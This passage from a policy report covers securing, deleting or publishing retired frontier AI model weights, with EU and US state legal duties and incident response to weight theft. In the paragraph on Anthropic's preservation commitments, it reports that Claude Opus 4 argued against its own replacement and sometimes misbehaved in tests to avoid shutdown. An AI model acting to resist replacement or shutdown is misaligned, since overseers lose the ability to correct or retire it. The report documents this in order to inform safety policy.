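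| Deletion | An auditor confirms that no known copy is left | July 2028 if the owner deletes it at retirement; otherwise no date | July 2028 if the owner deletes it at retirement; otherwise no date |

The cyber checkpoint adds almost nothing to what attackers can do after October 2027. The commercial-value rule keeps it protected for another 17 months, and the fixed term for more than four years. This extra protection costs money but harms nobody. For the biology checkpoint, the same two rules end protection too early, by nearly six years and three years respectively. If the owner had relied on the average benchmark score, the public-equivalent rule would have ended protection even earlier, more than seven years before the defences were ready.

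For a single dangerous ability, the owner can stop at whichever comes first, a public equivalent or working defences, because either makes the stolen copy add little. A real frontier checkpoint usually has several dangerous abilities in one file, and a thief gets all of them. The end date for the file is therefore

end of containment = the latest, across its dangerous abilities, of the earlier of (public equivalent, working defences)

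If one checkpoint had both abilities in the example, its hacking skill would stop mattering in October 2027 and its biological skill in January 2035, so the owner would have to guard the file until then or delete it. A developer that keeps dangerous biology out of its general model could shorten that model's containment period by more than seven years.

Nobody in January 2027 could know these dates. But the owner can write down the tests, name an outsider to check them, and repeat them whenever a stronger open-weight model appears or a major defence starts or stops working. A commercial date or a fixed term can then serve as a reminder to review the file.

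The owner can also stop protecting a checkpoint before the extra harm from a theft falls to zero. If guarding an old checkpoint costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of theft by four percentage points, it is worth the money as long as a theft would do more than $125 million of extra harm ($5 million ÷ 0.04). This calculation assumes that the owner can extend protection a year at a time but can never restore it after ending it. When the estimated harm is close to $125 million, guarding the checkpoint for an unnecessary year would therefore cost less than ending protection too soon.

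## Storing, deleting or releasing a retired checkpoint

A rule for ending protection covers only the copies the developer knows about. By the time a model is retired, its weights may be on servers in several partners' data centres, in backups and on researchers' machines. Retirement is a good time to find every copy, because the engineers who ran the model are probably still available and the hardware for testing it is still set up.

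### Six steps at retirement

| Step | What commonly goes wrong | How an auditor would notice |
|---|---|---|
| List every copy | The list covers the version on sale but omits backups and research versions | Storage bills or network logs show large files that are not on the list |
| Assign an owner | The product team breaks up and nobody takes over | The owner on record has left, or cannot say who has access |
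| Reassess the danger | Staff reuse the tests from release day, or test only the version with refusals | The tests are older than the best open-weight model, or the tested file is not the stored one |
| Choose an outcome | Nobody decides, so the files stay where they are | The records contain no dated decision with reasons |
| Verify it | Staff treat a request to delete a file as proof that it is gone | The auditor manages to restore a "deleted" file from a backup |
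| Set a review date | The date passes, or a strong open-weight model comes out and nobody repeats the tests | The review is overdue, or the file has no date at all |

The list should cover more than the version customers used. Developers save a model many times during training, and a late save may be almost as capable as the finished model. They also make fine-tuned versions for particular tasks, compressed versions that need fewer chips, and, for safety tests, versions that don't refuse requests. A thief would probably prefer a version without refusals because he wouldn't have to remove them himself.

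A search for copies of the main file will miss most fine-tuned and lower-precision versions. Security staff often recognise a file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned version looks like an unrelated file. Searching by size can fail too, because a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight but only half a terabyte at four.

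The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the text of the EU's Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models. The Code calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and alerts when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage. Its definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

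An auditor can estimate how many copies of a checkpoint are missing from a list by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 30 copies from storage bills, the other finds 28 from network logs, and 24 of these are the same, making 34 different copies. The second team found 24 of the first team's 30, or 80 per cent. If the searches are independent, its 28 copies are also about 80 per cent of the total. That puts the total at about 35, so both teams have probably missed one copy. The method does not work for a copy that someone has deliberately hidden from both teams.

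The owner should be a named person who can spend money on protecting the file and refuse access to it. One way to comply with the Code is to make research or product executives responsible for a model's risks and have another executive without those duties, such as a chief risk officer, monitor them. The chief risk officer may be the better owner of a retired model, because a head of products has little reason to think about it. Many companies may not have such an officer. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company a score of zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores are based on what companies wrote in their frameworks, so actual practice could be better.

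### Keeping the weights

Researchers can use stored weights to compare old models with new ones. A company that expects a lawsuit over a model may also have to keep the weights, because American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence. If a thief turns out to have a copy, the owner can use its own copy to find out what the thief can do.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) is the clearest public promise to store old models. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had not seen any other AI company go this far.

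Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular old models, and researchers can still learn from them. Retirement may also create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved when the test left it no other way to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that changing how it retires models will make retirement less concerning to them. The fourth reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is model welfare, the possibility that a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use and to keep the record, but it did not promise to act on the model's preferences.

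Anthropic still commits to "long-term preservation of model weights" on its list of retired models, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. This probably means access through Anthropic's own servers, since the 2025 statement discusses the cost of running old models for the public.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to software developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not commit to doing the same for other models. Continued access makes theft easier to attempt because the weights have to stay online.

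The 2025 statement does not cover how Anthropic will protect the weights or what happens to them if the company closes. In that case, a buyer or creditor could end up with the files. The statement also does not cover intermediate checkpoints or extra copies, so Anthropic could keep one well-guarded copy of each model and delete the rest without breaking its promise.

### Offline storage, split keys and key destruction

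Storing a two-terabyte checkpoint costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices, and Anthropic called preservation a small and low-cost step. Protecting the checkpoint from theft is more expensive.

With offline storage, the owner keeps the weights on disks or tapes in a guarded place with no network connection. Hackers then cannot reach them remotely, but an employee or burglar still can, and a disk that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. Regular checks of the file's hash show whether it is intact, but not whether someone has copied it. The protection also lapses whenever someone connects the disk to a computer to run the model. The owner must also keep the software that runs the model, or the weights may be useless by the time a researcher wants them.

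Encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can read it. The Code calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security and for the key to be kept in a security chip. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try every 256-bit key. A thief would therefore try to steal the key, which the owner can make harder by splitting it among several people.

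The usual method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 42. The owner picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as y = 42 + 7x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 49), (2, 56), (3, 63) and so on. Any two people can draw the line and read off 42. One person learns nothing, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

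Suppose five people each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking what they hold in a given year, the figure from Nevo's example. If each of them has the whole key, the chance that at least one leaks it is nearly 10 per cent. If each has one share of the key and a thief needs three of the five, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000. The owner also needs three shares, so if each has a 5 per cent chance of getting lost, the chance that the owner is locked out is about 1 in 860. These calculations assume that the five people act independently.

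Splitting the key does not help once the holders combine their shares, because the complete key and the readable weights are then on one machine, where an intruder can wait for them. The Code reduces this risk by allowing decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank unfinished security work by importance. Protecting weights with special hardware while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing them came eighth.

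An owner can delete an encrypted model by destroying every copy of the key, which makes the file useless. Destroying a few keys is much easier than tracking down terabytes of data on old backup tapes. But it has no effect on a copy that somebody made before the encryption, and nobody can prove that every copy of the key is gone.

### Deleting the weights

Deleting the checkpoint leaves nothing for a future thief to take, and the owner no longer has to pay for guards or keep track of who has access. But deletion cannot be undone, and it makes later research on the checkpoint impossible.

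An ordinary delete command often leaves the data on the disk until new data overwrites it, and cloud services may keep automatic backups for weeks. Even careful deletion leaves some doubt when there are many copies. If an auditor is 99 per cent sure that each of 34 copies is gone, and the chance of error for each copy is independent of the others, the chance that all are gone is only about 71 per cent (0.99^34).

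Deleting some of the copies can bring most of the benefit of deleting them all. Suppose each of the 34 copies has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year. If the risks are independent, a thief has a 29 per cent chance of getting at least one. Deleting 33 copies lowers the chance to 1 per cent, and the owner can still study the model. The real improvement would be smaller, because copies on the same server share much of their risk. The owner should usually delete the versions without refusals first, unless researchers have a particular need for them.

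One well-guarded copy is therefore a better default than complete deletion, which makes most sense for a dangerous checkpoint that researchers hardly need.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights ends containment for good.

Elon Musk's company xAI has published several of its older Grok models. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 in a raw form, without training for any specific task, according to Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself*. In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, which Musk called the company's best model of 2024, and he said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. He repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). TechBriefly describes a pattern of xAI publishing a model once its successor is stable.

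Musk presented the Grok 2.5 release as a step towards greater openness, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate*. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, places it in the competition with Chinese developers, who lead in free models. Neither reason concerns how dangerous the model is. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allows free research use and forbids using the model to train other large models, but these terms give little protection because criminals can ignore them.

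The Grok 2.5 release probably added little danger, because stronger open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, were already available that August. But tying a release to the developer's next product is safe only while public models are about as capable as the one being released. If a model were far ahead in biology, the same schedule could publish it years before a public equivalent or working defences existed. Before deciding whether to release weights, a developer should therefore retrain and test them as an attacker would, and compare them with the best open-weight models. Hosted access like that for Opus 3 serves many researchers and loyal users without releasing the weights.

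### What the law requires after retirement

The EU Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers have a strong incentive to sign it because regulators will assume that those who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. Three American states have passed binding laws, but none appears to have a clause that ends a developer's security duties when it retires a model.

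| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | During a model's development | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports from 1 January 2027; security framework from 1 January 2028 |
| End of security duties | Publication or secure deletion of the weights, or an exemption | No stated end | No stated end | No stated end |
| Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Yes, within five days | No | No | No |
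| Deadline for a reportable theft | Five days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Effect of retirement | Ends monitoring after release, but not security | None stated | Unclear | Affects how long the developer keeps audit reports |

Under the Code, a developer must keep protecting a retired model but no longer has to carry out post-release monitoring, so it may know less over time about how dangerous the model is. At a minimum, the protection must take account of insiders and of outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer that wants to stop a foreign state needs stronger protection.

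The Code also has a public-equivalent rule, which exempts a model from the security duties if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Since the open-weight Kimi K2.6 has passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that GPT-5's weights no longer need protection. That would be a mistake if GPT-5 were still better at biology. Signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to reduce serious risks, so the better reading is to compare the dangerous skills directly.

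Publishing the weights also ends the security duties, so a developer might be tempted to publish an old model to save money. But a signatory may make a model available only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and must update its risk report if the model's use will change materially.

California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights". The law does not define "unreleased", but the term is most naturally read to include a retired model whose weights were never published. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also explicitly includes risks from storing a model.

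A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in California only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. A theft that causes no such harm therefore doesn't have to be reported, even if the stolen model is extremely dangerous. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition.

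New York's law was originally stricter. Under the earlier text, developers would have had to report incidents including the theft and escape of model weights, according to the National Law Review. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* adds that the incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so the requirement could have applied even if nobody had been hurt. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the narrower version on 27 March 2026. The change matters most for old models, because a thief may keep one for years before anyone can connect it with an injury.

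New York's act covers only models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. A developer could argue that the act doesn't cover a model it built elsewhere and has since moved to secure storage. In Illinois, large developers must keep each audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but no similar period applies to the weights.

The state laws treat public equivalents differently from the Code. They exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a broad category that includes the models behind chatbots). The exclusion therefore does not apply just because a downloadable model gives the same dangerous advice.

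A retired model could still drop out of California's law if lawmakers raised the threshold in the definition of a frontier model, even though the model would be no less dangerous. Every year from 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update that definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. When the legislature passed the law, it noted that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

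### When someone has copied an old checkpoint

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code discovers on 1 February 2027 that someone copied a two-year-old checkpoint from a backup on a partner's server. The copying happened 11 months earlier. The developer should immediately ask the partner to preserve its logs, which many companies delete automatically after a year. It then needs to establish:

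- which version the thief took, and whether it had refusals;
- whether he got the whole file, and whether he could have obtained a key to decrypt it;
- what else he could reach from the same server;
- whether anybody has published the weights or used them in an attack.

The old checkpoint may matter less than what else the thief could reach. Open-weight models in late 2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of spring 2026, so a checkpoint from early 2025 would probably give criminals little that they couldn't already download. But the thief may also have taken a current checkpoint. Before concluding that the theft was minor, the developer should change its keys, cut off unnecessary access and check every other model on the partner's servers.

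The developer should also repeat the danger tests, in both hacking and biology, on its own copy of the stolen checkpoint. A developer that had deleted its copies would have to rely on two-year-old test results.

The Code gives the developer until 6 February to send the EU's AI Office a first report, which can list what the developer does not yet know. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer can resolve the incident without recovering the file, because the Code calls for corrective measures to repair harm "if possible" and to reduce the risk. The three state laws require no report if nobody has been hurt. A listed company may also have to tell investors if the theft is material.

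The developer should tell more people than the law requires. Government security agencies may recognise the thief's methods, and other AI companies that use the same partner need to check their own files. Established channels for sharing this information are still lacking. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of incident information second in importance and incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness. The developer can briefly delay a public announcement if it would warn the thief before investigators have secured the evidence. It must not mislead people in the meantime, since all three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

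The test results show which defences need strengthening. If the checkpoint can still find flaws in widely used software, the developer should report them to the software's makers and warn operators of equipment that nobody can patch. Because the thief has had the file for 11 months, those operators should also look for intruders already inside their networks. If the checkpoint is still unusually good at biology, the developer should warn health agencies and sellers of made-to-order DNA, and help the sellers test whether someone using the model could get a dangerous order past their checks.

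The developer should keep guarding its remaining copies after a theft, because another theft could give the checkpoint to a group with different aims. Guarding them becomes pointless only if the thief publishes the checkpoint or the tests show that an equivalent model is publicly available.
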